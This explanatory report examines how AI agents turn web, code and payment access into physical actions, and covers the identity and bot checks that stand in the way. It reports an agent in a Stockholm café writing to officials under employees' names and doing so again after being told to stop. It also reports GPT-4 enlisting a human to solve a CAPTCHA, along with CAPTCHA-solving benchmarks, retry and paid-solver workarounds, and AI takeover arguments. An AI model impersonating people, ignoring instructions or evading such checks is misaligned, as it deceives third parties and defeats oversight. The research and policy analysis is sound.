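# How AI agents with only digital access can act in the physical world

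## From a digital request to a physical event

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a payment card. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, the legal scholar Joshua Krook (2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots using the example of a train trip from Paris to London. A chatbot can tell a traveller which train to catch, while an agent can also book the ticket. The agent only has to send a request and a payment to affect the physical world, because the railway company then moves the passenger.

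Someone or something else always does the physical part of an agent's request. A person or firm that does it for the agent is an intermediary. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The term comes from the law of agency, where a landlord is the principal of the estate agent who lets the flat. Krook notes that the comparison fails in one way, because an AI agent also has standing instructions from its developer, which can make it refuse what the principal asks. An agent that places orders itself is an automated customer, whether or not a person approves each order.

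### What web, code and payment access allow

Engineers use the term affordance for something that an agent's tools and permissions let it do. With a browser, an agent can read prices and opening hours, fill in forms, write to sellers and log in to any account for which it has the password. This is often enough to book a service, since many small businesses take bookings by message and send the invoice afterwards.

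An agent that can run code can also use services through an API, an interface designed for software rather than for a person at a web page. To place an order, the program sends a product number, a quantity and an address in a fixed format, and the provider's computer returns an order number or an error code, so the agent has no buttons to misread. The agent usually still needs an account, because providers tend to give API access only to registered customers. Code also lets an agent check every ten minutes whether a parcel has moved, or send the same enquiry to forty workshops.

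Each API has its own format, so programmers used to have to connect each one by hand. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools and services. A provider runs an MCP server, which lists the available actions and what each one needs, and any agent that supports MCP can read the list and call an action. RentAHuman, a marketplace where agents hire people, accepts job postings through MCP. MCP makes a service easier for agents to use, but the provider may not want them as customers.

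The simplest way for an agent to pay a provider is with the principal's own card, which the agent either types in or finds already stored in an account. Krook describes this arrangement on the freelance platforms Fiverr and Upwork, where an agent given the principal's card details or login can message workers, complete the forms and make the final payment. The purchase looks to the bank much like any other by the same cardholder. But a card number doesn't record what the principal meant to buy, so a confused agent can spend up to the card's limit.

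A delegated payment token limits that risk. A payment company issues the token for a particular purpose, and the agent uses it in place of the card number, which it never sees. The token typically has a maximum amount and an expiry date, and sometimes a single permitted seller. A purchase outside these terms fails. Both the seller and the payment company have to support the scheme, so the agent can't use a token to pay, for example, a handyman who wants a bank transfer.

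An agent can pay in cryptocurrency without a card, because whoever holds the secret key controls the funds, and a program can hold a key as easily as a person can. But few ordinary shops accept cryptocurrency, and nobody can reverse a transfer to the wrong address. Exchanges that swap it for ordinary money must often establish who the customer is under "know your customer" (KYC) rules.

### Hiring a person, ordering a service, commanding a machine

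A route is a repeatable way to turn a digital request into a physical action. An agent can use three kinds of routes.

An agent can hire a person by sending a request in ordinary language, and the worker can use common sense to fill in missing details. Krook stresses that a hired person can drive, carry things and deal with other people face to face, and also has senses that the agent lacks. For example, a courier can report that food smells off before delivering it. Because workers use their own judgement, they may also ask awkward questions, misunderstand the request or decline it.

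The agent can also order a service from a firm, such as a parcel delivery, a machined bracket or a laboratory test. The agent buys a result, and the firm decides who produces it and how. The agent has less to explain because the firm has already defined its standard services, but it has to talk to the sales department about anything else. A firm also has its own rules about whom it serves and what it will make, and it usually has more to lose than a gig worker if an order turns out badly.

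Third, an agent can command a machine, such as a door lock, a heating system or a robot arm. Nobody at the site has to agree when the command is sent, and the machine carries it out as written, including any mistakes. But people must already have installed the machine, connected it to a network and decided who can control it.

In practice the kinds overlap. A delivery firm may pass the order to a gig worker, and a laboratory that sells tests by the plate may use robots for most of the pipetting. The kind that matters to the agent is the one it deals with directly, because that determines how it must phrase the request and who can refuse it.

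### The five steps, with a shelf

The agent follows the same five steps on every route: it finds a provider, is accepted as a customer, pays, has the action carried out, and confirms the result. Suppose an office manager tells an agent to get a flat-pack shelf assembled in the third-floor meeting room by Friday, for no more than 80 euros.

The agent starts by searching for a provider, and gets back listings, prices, reviews and perhaps a few replies to messages. Some listings will be out of date, and some providers will not cover the area. A less obvious problem is an incomplete job description. If the manager forgot to mention that the shelf has to be fixed to a plasterboard wall, the agent, which cannot see the wall, will not catch the omission, and a worker who brings only a screwdriver will have to come back. The same problem arises in outsourcing software development, where, as Arvind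 Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) remark in *AI as Normal Technology*, much of the effort goes into specifying what one wants.

To post the job, the agent needs an account. It submits a name, an e-mail address and a phone number, and the platform sends a confirmation code. The platform may also require a CAPTCHA (a web-page test meant to admit people and stop programs) or an identity document. If the office already has an account and the manager has shared the login, the agent can sign in within seconds. Otherwise it may be unable to post the job, even with a sound job description and a budget. The platform's terms may also forbid automated use, in which case the platform could close the account after the booking.

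To pay, the agent submits the details and receives an approval, a refusal or a notice that the cardholder must confirm the purchase on a phone. If the cardholder is a manager who is in a meeting, the purchase has to wait. If the payment page times out, the agent cannot tell whether the payment went through, and trying again can result in two people being booked to assemble the same shelf.

On Thursday, the worker messages the agent from the lobby because reception doesn't know about the visit. The agent has already sent the address, the time and the assembly manual. It can reply within seconds if it is still running and checks its messages, but it cannot go to the lobby itself, so it has to reach the manager or someone at the desk. Twenty minutes later, the worker writes again to say that the box is four screws short. The agent can pay extra for a trip to the hardware shop or move the job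 to another day, but the 80 euros did not allow for either option.

Finally, the agent asks for a photograph and has to decide whether the job is done. The photograph shows a shelf against a wall but not whether the shelf wobbles, and it comes from the person waiting to be paid. In an office, the agent can easily check by asking the manager to push the shelf, but this requires a trustworthy person in the building. An agent that orders work at an empty site must either pay a second stranger to check the first one's work or trust the photograph.

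When a machine carries out the request, the steps are the same but shorter. The agent finds the device instead of a provider, and the device accepts the request if the agent has valid credentials. Someone may have paid for the device years ago. Confirmation comes from a sensor, which can miss things too. A smart lock may report that its bolt is extended while the door is open.

Modest failure rates compound over five steps. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the job succeeds about 95% of the time. An agent that can try three separate routes to the same goal, each with a 59% chance of success, fails on all of them only about 7% of the time. This assumes that the three failures are independent, which they often aren't. If all three providers require an identity document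 that the agent does not have, three routes are no better than one.

### Capability and power

Since long before such agents existed, writers on AI risk have disagreed about how much an agent can achieve this way. One side holds that, for a capable enough system, internet access is access to the physical world.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, imagined an AI far beyond human ability that uses laboratories and couriers to obtain the beginnings of its own molecular manufacturing. He guessed that this might take a week, and presented the details as only his own idea of how it might happen. His general claim was that such an AI would combine its capabilities, as an intruder combines several minor flaws to take over a computer, and would look for another path whenever one was blocked. The scenario relies on demanding assumptions about physics and biology.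 A parcel holds very little material, and production on any significant scale requires premises, equipment, permits and time, however intelligent the AI is.

A later version does not depend on the exotic technology. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) assumes AIs with roughly human abilities that can each do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. It also assumes, for the sake of argument, that they coordinate against humanity. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a workforce equal to roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. In response to the objection that these AIs would have no bodies, Karnofsky argues that they could recruit human allies, operate robots remotely and earn money through research and trading. The allies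 could rent servers and acquire property, so the official owners would be human. By analogy, Karnofsky argues that people on Earth would have reason to worry if a vast number of highly skilled humans on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation through the internet alone.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of rival positions, describes the view that permission to send e-mail would alone give a superintelligent AI vast power, because it would know exactly what to write to get people to act. Krook makes the smaller claim that relatively simple agents can already cause physical harm through hired workers, without advanced robotics. Krook's evidence is mainly that the hiring platforms exist and that agents can use them, which doesn't show how often the work gets done.

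The strongest version of this argument is that an AI system can try many routes and replace the ones that fail, so no single route has to be reliable. A system that can earn money, persuade people and run in many copies can tolerate a high failure rate, because most things are for sale to anyone who pays.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they dispute that power automatically follows. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and split the feared chain of events into two steps: rising capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. They argue that people who expect superintelligence have largely given up on preventing the first step and rely instead on alignment, the effort to ensure that even a very powerful system does not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor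 would focus on keeping more capable systems from gaining more power.

They believe it can hold because of how organisations adopt technology. A system has to prove reliable where little is at stake long before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as fast as possible ran red lights or stole the paperclips, it would be taken out of service the same day. Progress through such trials is slow. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades because safety limited how much each round of road experience could expand on the last, whereas the game-playing program AlphaZero learned from its own games in hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. In the case of the shelf,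 a better model would write a better job description, but the reception desk, the identity check and the bank's confirmation request would remain.

A handyman platform sells to strangers without requiring a track record. For cases like that, the paper relies on a different defence, which is to put controls where the harm would occur. It proposes that companies give each system only the access its task requires, build in circuit breakers that halt operations past a set threshold, and screen purchases of dangerous materials at the point of sale. The paper does not cover military AI.

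In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) draws a similar distinction from political history. Patel argues that power in the real world comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, and that brilliance is a poor guide to who has it. For example, Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but died a pauper, while Britain, which had many inventors like him, built an empire. Patel does not rule out AI that seeks power, and expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means. One reader objected that machines need not divide talents as humans do, because thousands of copies of one model could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people and pursue a shared goal.

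The distinction is common ground to some extent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats a system's capabilities and an "enabling deployment environment" as separate factors in how humans might lose control of AI. The disagreement is over how much the environment can restrain a highly capable system.

Experience with real agents can help test these two views. The first gains support if agents complete all five steps with unfamiliar providers and no human help, if they get past a refusal by finding another provider, and above all if their success rate rises with each new model while the providers' checks stay the same. It would gain more support if agents covered their expenses with money they had earned. The second gains support if better models keep getting stuck at the same points, such as the sign-up page or the locked front door, or if the successes depended on an account,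 a company or staff that people had set up beforehand. An agent that spends its principal's money under its principal's name shows that it can use power someone lent it, which is weaker evidence that it could acquire power itself.

A single demonstration will not settle much either way, because an agent that succeeds once may fail on the next four attempts. Reliability has lagged behind accuracy, so Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors have proposed that developers measure the two separately, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Evidence about persuasion needs similar care. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They gave little weight to experiments in which subjects gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often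 donate willingly. By that standard, a worker who took a serious personal risk because an agent asked would be evidence against their prediction, while one who accepted a fair wage from an agent to put up a shelf would only show that people work for pay.

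## CAPTCHAs, bot detection and signed agents

An agent that wants to hire someone to assemble a shelf faces its first check on the handyman platform's sign-up page. The platform has a second or two to decide whether to let the visitor open an account. It can ask the visitor to solve a puzzle, and a script on the page can record behaviour such as typing rhythm, mouse movements and scrolling. The platform can also see the visitor's network address and the browser's technical details, such as screen size, time zone and plugins, which together form a browser fingerprint. A returning customer also has a history of orders, payments and complaints.

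A traditional CAPTCHA checks only the visitor's answer to a puzzle. Many newer ones also check the visitor's movements while solving it, and sites often show the puzzle only when the traffic already looks automated. Solving the puzzle doesn't establish who the visitor is. For that, a site needs identity documents or a liveness check, which tests that a live person is in front of the camera.

### How often AI systems pass

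In spring 2025, CAPTCHAs still stopped most agents. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested agents on 20 modern puzzles, each of a different type. People solved 93.3% on average, and even the best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3 model, did far worse.

Newer models soon solved some puzzles of this kind reliably. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro solved an animal-selection puzzle on the first attempt every time. Leading models succeeded 80–90% of the time on Bingo, which requires swapping two cells to complete a row.

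Liu and colleagues responded with 27 new types of puzzle. Some require the visitor to follow something that changes over time, and others to keep a count across several steps. Leading models had single-digit success rates, while people solved nearly all of the puzzles quickly. The gap is partly due to selection, because they tested candidate puzzles on models and people and kept the ones that only people could solve. The result still shows that such puzzles existed in early 2026. Earlier designs, from distorted text to image grids, also worked until models improved.

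In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) varied the conditions more systematically. They gave eight models ten types of CAPTCHA in a simulated browser. Each model looked at the page, clicked or dragged, and saw the result, repeating this until it submitted an answer or ran out of time. They repeated the test on pages with irrelevant or misleading content, and with harder versions of the puzzles. In a further test, a correct answer counted only if the recorded clicks and drags were consistent with solving the puzzle. The table gives the success rates of the five leading models, in per cent.

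| Model | Clean page (10 types) | Cluttered page (10 types) | Harder puzzles (5 types) | Movements also checked (8 types) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 62.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | 65.8 | 24.0 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 37.0 | 26.3 |
| Grok 4 | 58.2 | 48.8 | 9.0 | 11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4 | 26.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Copying out distorted text, the original form of CAPTCHA, no longer stops any of these models, and four of the five got it right every time on a clean page. Checking movements affected the strongest model most. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 88% of the same eight types when only the answer counted, so it usually found the solution but didn't produce a convincing record of the movements leading to it. Song and colleagues conclude that agents can't yet reliably stand in for people at such checks. However, developers have since released stronger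 models, and the benchmark doesn't reproduce everything commercial detection systems examine.

An agent with a low success rate can also get past a CAPTCHA by retrying. If a site allows three attempts and each has an independent 45% chance of success, the agent gets through about 83% of the time (1 − 0.55³). Liu and colleagues regard even a 50% pass rate as a critical failure, since one success is enough to get in.

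### A price rather than a wall

Even a CAPTCHA that no program could solve would not keep programs out, because their operators can pay people to solve it. Commercial services have sold solutions for years. Marti Motoyama and colleagues found in 2010 that a thousand solutions cost about a dollar. They proposed judging a CAPTCHA by comparing the price of a solution with the value of what it protects. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 got a TaskRabbit worker to help it with a CAPTCHA.

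When each CAPTCHA answer costs a tenth of a cent, a spammer who earns less than that from each fake account loses money, but someone booking an 80-euro job wouldn't notice the cost. CAPTCHAs therefore protect a site much better against mass sign-ups of little value than against one customer with a real order. Most routes to a physical event need only one account. An agent with an attentive principal may not have to pay at all, since it can ask the principal to solve the puzzle.

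### Recognising an agent by its behaviour

Sites can instead watch how a visitor behaves after the puzzle, or without one. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. They recorded about 1,000 runs by each of seven browsing agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, and compared them with runs by 56 students. They then trained a program to tell the visitors apart.

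Browser fingerprints were of limited use because several agents had the same one. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished agents from people and from one another. The program detected all seven agents, while the detection service of Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the web, detected one.

These results come from students at a single university and one purpose-built website. A real shop also serves customers who use screen readers or have a tremor, and it loses business if it mistakes them for software. Wang and colleagues warn that future agents may behave more like people. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) reports that two behavioural measurements were enough to identify agents that control a browser through standard automation software, and that every visitor flagged as an agent was one. The paper leaves open whether this holds for other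 kinds of agents. An agent that orders through an API doesn't move a mouse, so the provider has to rely on the account instead.

Cloudflare has since launched its own behavioural system, Precursor, which follows a visitor through the whole session. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, contrast it with one-time hurdles such as CAPTCHAs, which leave abusive traffic unchecked once it has passed them. Precursor made 206 million evaluations in one 24-hour period. Suspicious behaviour often appeared only mid-session, and control often passed from a person to an agent and back, as when a shopper browses in person but leaves the checkout to an assistant. Lee and Elmore want Precursor, too, to raise costs for bot developers, so that imitating a person across many pages becomes uneconomic.

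### Agents that identify themselves

A shop that detects software placing an order may still want the sale, so it would help if agents could identify themselves reliably. An agent can put its name in the user-agent string, the text a browser sends to identify itself to a site, but any other program can copy that text. Its operator can publish a list of the agent's network addresses, but these change and other services may share them. Cloudflare (2025) made both points in arguing for cryptographic signatures instead.

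The resulting method, Web Bot Auth, uses a pair of linked keys. According to Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* documentation, the agent's operator creates the pair, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory. The operator's software signs web requests with the private key, and the site, or Cloudflare on its behalf, checks each signature against the public key. An impostor can copy the agent's name but can't produce a valid signature without the private key. According to *Verify an AI Agent*, the method became a de facto standard because Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI all put it into production. As of August 2026, it was still based on three drafts that no working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that would standardise it, had adopted as a single document.

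Cloudflare gave these agents their own category, "signed agents", in August 2025. According to Lee's *The age of agents*, the first four were ChatGPT agent, Goose from the payments company Block, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. The last two provide remote browsers in which other people run agents, and they sign the requests those agents make. A valid signature from Browserbase therefore proves that its systems sent the request, but doesn't identify the customer whose agent made it.

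In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (2026), the payments consultant David Birch asks three questions about an order: which agent placed it, whom the agent acts for, and whether that person actually told it to buy. A signature identifies only the agent. Birch finds the same gap in Visa's and Mastercard's schemes, which can show a merchant that an agent is registered with the card network but don't by themselves provide portable, legally recognised proof of whom it acts for and what that person authorised. If a handyman turns up and nobody at the address has heard of the booking, the platform can tell which company's software sent the request but not whom to bill.

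In *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), Cloudflare argues that an agent hosted on a company's servers stands between the site and the user, so the site can no longer see who the user is. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes one partial remedy, a "Hashed User ID", which is a scrambled code that can single out one account without naming its owner. A site can use it to act against one abusive customer of a shared agent without blocking the rest. Cloudflare has also announced a coalition to bring agent identity before standards bodies, but hasn't named its members.

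Signing also doesn't reveal agents whose operators choose not to sign. An operator may also identify itself only some of the time. Cloudflare (2025) reported that Perplexity, an AI search company, first visited sites under its declared name but appeared to disguise its crawlers and return when a site blocked it. A site that admits signed agents therefore still needs a way to detect unsigned ones.

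### Who decides whether an agent may shop

Once a site can recognise agents, its owner can set a policy for them. In July 2026 Cloudflare gave all its customers separate controls for three uses of AI: search, model training, and agents that act for a person. *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker) announced that from 15 September sites new to Cloudflare would by default block agents and training crawlers on pages with ads, because the owner presumably wants a person to see the ads. Owners can change the setting. Checkout pages seldom carry ads, so the default probably hinders an agent comparing providers more than one ready to order.

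Cloudflare also changed what "verified" means for bots. The operator must represent the bot honestly and not abuse its access, but verification no longer guarantees entry, because the site must also allow that category of bot. Unverified bots remain blocked by default. Lee and Becker call the possible loss of trusted status "a deterrent with teeth", since more than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare. They concede that the system may not extend to users who can't risk being identifiable.

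In November, Cloudflare added tools for site owners to see and manage visits by personal agents (*See the agents, set the terms*, 2026). Cloudflare sells bot management, so it has a commercial interest in this approach. It argues that blocking all intermediaries will stop being practical once most traffic comes from agents, though Rijo notes that it gives neither the agents' current share of traffic nor a date when they will reach a majority.

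Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 to keep the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser out of its store. The assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things at the user's direction. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law.

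In March 2026 a district court sided with Amazon and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. The court found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's authorisation even where the account holder had given permission, according to *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), by the law firm Cooley.

On 4 August the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that the court held Amazon was unlikely to win on its federal claim because Perplexity itself does not "access" Amazon's computers through the assistant. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon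 Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September after a further challenge by Amazon.

The court confined its decision to the facts before it and set no broader principles for agentic AI, according to Retail Insight Network. Comet runs on the user's own computer, so a court might treat an agent differently if it runs on its operator's servers. Lifting the injunction against Perplexity doesn't oblige Amazon to serve Comet, and Amazon can still look for technical ways to recognise it. Comet was one of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues could identify from behaviour alone.

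## Identity documents, liveness checks and electronic ID

A signature on a web request shows a site which company's software placed the order, but not which person wants it. To learn that, the site has to check someone's identity. Banks and some other firms must do so under "know your customer" (KYC) rules, which exist mainly to stop money laundering. A handyman platform usually doesn't have to check the people who book jobs. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to collect identity details from the traders who sell through them, but not from buyers. An agent that only buys things is therefore more likely to face an identity check when it opens a payment account or deals with a public authority than when it places an order.

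People often expect one check to settle three separate questions: whether a human is present, which human it is, and who will direct the account afterwards. Someone who passes a liveness check may be holding another person's passport, and a customer with a genuine passport may later hand the account to software.

### What each step establishes

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Choong and colleagues, 2025), a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the term identity proofing for the process in which an applicant gives a provider evidence of who they are. The provider can then vouch for that identity at one of three levels of assurance. The highest level requires an attended session on site, but most commercial checks take place remotely, on the applicant's own phone.

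The applicant usually starts by photographing a passport, identity card or driving licence. Software reads the text, looks for signs of alteration and compares the layout with genuine documents of the same type. Passports and many identity cards also contain a chip that a phone can read. The issuing state has signed the data on the chip, so a valid signature shows that nobody has changed the name or portrait since. These checks are evidence that the document is genuine, but they don't show whether the applicant is its owner.

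The applicant takes a selfie, and software scores how closely the face resembles the portrait in the document. The provider sets the minimum score. A higher minimum rejects more impostors but also more genuine customers, such as people whose passport photo is nine years old. A high score links the face to the document, but a photograph of the document's owner can score as high as the owner's live face.

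A liveness check is meant to close that gap. Active systems ask the applicant to do something, such as turn their head, while passive systems only analyse the image. Passing the check is evidence that a live person was in front of the camera at that moment, but it doesn't establish who the person was without the document and the match.

The provider then looks up the name, date of birth and address in sources such as population registers or credit files to confirm that such a person exists. It also compares the name with sanctions lists to check whether the firm may deal with them. Common names cause false alarms, which staff have to clear by hand. If the customer is a company, a bank must also find out who owns and controls it.

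Once the account is open, the provider monitors it by comparing the customer's behaviour with what it expected. A customer who declared a modest salary and now receives forty payments a day from strangers may have to explain them or take another selfie. Monitoring is the only part of the process that looks at how the customer uses the account, and an agent that books one handyman a month is unlikely to stand out.

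### How often the checks accept fakes

Some of the best public evidence comes from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which tests commercial products at a facility in Maryland. Its 2025 series tested the parts of an identity check separately. In one test, systems from 16 vendors compared 1,632 volunteers' selfies with their identity documents, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that most of the systems could match them and some did it well.

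Document checking went much worse. DHS tested seven systems on genuine identity documents from Maryland and California and on fraudulent ones. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one system met the target for rejecting fakes and another met the target for accepting genuine documents, but none met both. The result applies to software that judges a document from its picture, not to checks of passport chips, which carry a state's digital signature that is much harder to imitate than a printed card.

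Liveness checks varied widely in how many attacks they stopped. The best of 18 systems in the 2025 test accepted none of the attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. In an earlier DHS test, four systems stopped every attack, while the worst accepted 88% of the faces shown on screens and printouts, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The median was 2%, but a service's protection depends on the product it bought. Results also depended on the applicant's phone. A NIST evaluation published in 2023 found a similar spread among 82 liveness algorithms from 45 developers, none of which caught every type of attack.

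These tests mostly measured presentation attacks, in which someone holds a picture, a screen or a mask in front of a real camera. In an injection attack, the checking software receives digital media that no camera recorded. A system with a perfect score against printouts may have no defence against injection. According to NIST's slides, *Digital Identity Guidelines Rev 4*, the latest revision of its guidelines added protections against deepfakes and injection. At the middle level of assurance, remote checks without a live operator must now analyse the media for signs of AI generation, according to iProov (2025). iProov, which sells protection against compromised data streams, adds that very few products can detect them.

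Human reviewers are a weak backstop against synthetic faces. In a peer-reviewed experiment from 2022, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid asked 315 people to sort real faces from synthetic ones. They were right 48% of the time, about the same as chance. A second group, which received training and feedback, reached 59%. The participants judged still portraits, and a reviewer on a video call has more information, but image generators have improved a great deal since then.

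Laboratory error rates don't measure how many fake customers banks admit. In November 2024 the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, FinCEN, warned that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes, often as fraudulent identity documents, but its figures cover only the cases that banks noticed.

### A genuine person who lends an identity

Better detection of fakes doesn't help when a real person passes the checks and then gives an agent access to the account. Suppose the office manager from the shelf example opens a payment account with a genuine passport and a live selfie, and gives the agent the login the next day. The provider correctly identified the manager when the account was opened. After that, it sees only a correct password and perhaps a new device, so it has no evidence of who chose the handyman.

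In this case the manager is the agent's principal, knows about the orders and will answer for them. If a stranger instead opened the account for a fee and never looked at it again, the documents, selfie and database results could be just as good. The provider would then have the true name of somebody who may know nothing about what the agent is buying. Banks have long dealt with a similar problem in money mules, whose accounts other people use to move criminal proceeds.

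A named account holder still gives investigators someone to question. Lending an identity is also riskier than solving somebody's CAPTCHA, because the lender could have the account closed or be prosecuted. A provider can also ask for a new selfie before a large payment, which would stop an agent if the account holder couldn't be reached or no longer wanted to cooperate. The selfie can't show whether the holder understands the payment.

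A person can also lose control of their electronic ID without lending it to anyone. Fortune's *Why going cashless has turned Sweden from one of the safest countries* (2024) describes a 20-year-old from Linköping who had just made a sale on a second-hand clothing app when she received a message asking her to verify her details to complete it. The link opened her real electronic ID app, and she used it herself while a fraudster directed events. Within minutes she discovered that she had been robbed.

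### Electronic ID and the café in Stockholm

A bank or state checks a person's identity once and issues an electronic ID, which the person can then use at many services. The Swedish system BankID stores a secret key in an app that the holder opens with a code, fingerprint or face. When a website requests a login, the holder approves it in the app. According to Fortune, nearly all Swedish adults use BankID. Monperrus's *BankID digital exclusion* describes it as close to a monopoly and criticises the exclusion of people who can't get it. Software can't get it either, because banks issue BankID only to individuals with a Swedish personal identity number.

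Many Swedish government services require this kind of login, including the tax agency's online services and the portal for registering a company. Private firms may start to require it too. Freja's *Power Companies Need their Customers to Have E-identification* describes new Swedish rules on strong authentication of power companies' customers. Freja sells a rival electronic ID, however, so it has an interest in a broad reading of the rules.

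In spring 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that gives AI agents real businesses to run, put an agent named Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. The company signed the lease and formally employed the staff, so the agent had a legal entity and several people supporting it from the start. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the agent read the lease and drew up a list of tasks, including registering the food business. The Associated Press story *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the agent obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating.

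A Swedish café needs permission from the police to put tables on a public pavement. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account, which says that the agent applied through the police's online service, "which didn't require BankID". The agent had never seen the street, but it generated a sketch of it and attached that to the application. The police sent the application back for revision, and the agent eventually succeeded.

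With no identity check at submission, the only obstacle was an official who looked at the drawing. The official caught a mistake that a BankID check would have missed, since a café owner with a valid login can also submit a bad sketch. But the review took police time, and many agents could submit many sketches. Willison objects on ethical grounds because the officials and suppliers who had to correct the agent's errors never agreed to take part, and he thinks a human operator should approve any outgoing action that affects other people.

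E-mail is an even more open channel because senders don't have to prove who they are. PYMNTS reports that the agent wrote to the alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee because it reasoned that officials would answer a human name faster. After being told to stop, it did so again under a different colleague's name. The agent needed no forged document and wasn't trying to get past an identity check.

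The café is a rough natural experiment. It involved one business and one agent, which ran on Google's Gemini during the setup and on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by June, according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). The services also differed in more than their logins. Still, the agent could complete a police form on its own, but it needed a person to deal with other Swedish authorities that require a credential it had no way to hold.

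A London licensing case gives some idea of the work that open channels can create for an authority. Westminster City Council received a large number of AI-generated complaints about the nightclub Heaven while it was reviewing the club's licence. *Heaven nightclub*, by the barristers' chambers 11KBW, recounts that the council's licensing sub-committee heard evidence on whether the supposed complainants existed and whether their claims were true, and then disregarded the complaints. A local businessman had generated two of the e-mails and pleaded guilty in April 2026 to making a false statement. Although a person was behind this case, the council needed a hearing to establish that the complainants weren't real.

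### Permission to act for someone

A principal could give an agent the code to an electronic ID, but the rules forbid it. The Swedish Energy Agency's *Application for access to Cesar account*, a form for one of its registers, states that only the recipient may use the ID. Norway has a separate system, also named BankID, whose terms explicitly mention software. Staugaard (2026) reports in the Norwegian newsletter *Ukens notater #91* that the issuer, Stø, treats use by a robot or similar program as a serious breach and can block the ID and end the contract the same day.

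Staugaard, who uses an agent for all online shopping, accepts the rule. The same login gives access to the bank, the tax return and the health records, and can be used to sign for a loan. The agent got stuck at BankID on its first purchase, so Staugaard told it to use the payment app Vipps instead. The agent now does everything up to the payment, then enters a phone number, and Staugaard approves the request on the phone. This works even if the shop doesn't support agents, and a person sees the amount before the money moves.

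Staugaard would like a way to give an agent a mandate rather than an identity. The agent could compare insurance policies but not cancel one, or read a child's weekly school plan but not write to the teacher. It could spend up to a set amount, and anything above that would need a fingerprint or face scan. The system would log every action, and the principal could withdraw the mandate at any time. This would give a provider direct evidence about who directs the account, which an ordinary login can't.

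The Swedish tax agency lets a taxpayer appoint a representative, such as an accountant, who logs in with their own electronic ID. An AI agent has no electronic ID of its own. Danske Bank has opened an MCP server that gives its customers' agents access without any change to BankID, and according to Staugaard it is the first Nordic bank to do so. Commercial interests may also slow the spread of agent access. Banks and insurers pay for each BankID login, and Staugaard doubts that they want agents endlessly comparing their terms.

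### The EU wallet and proof of personhood

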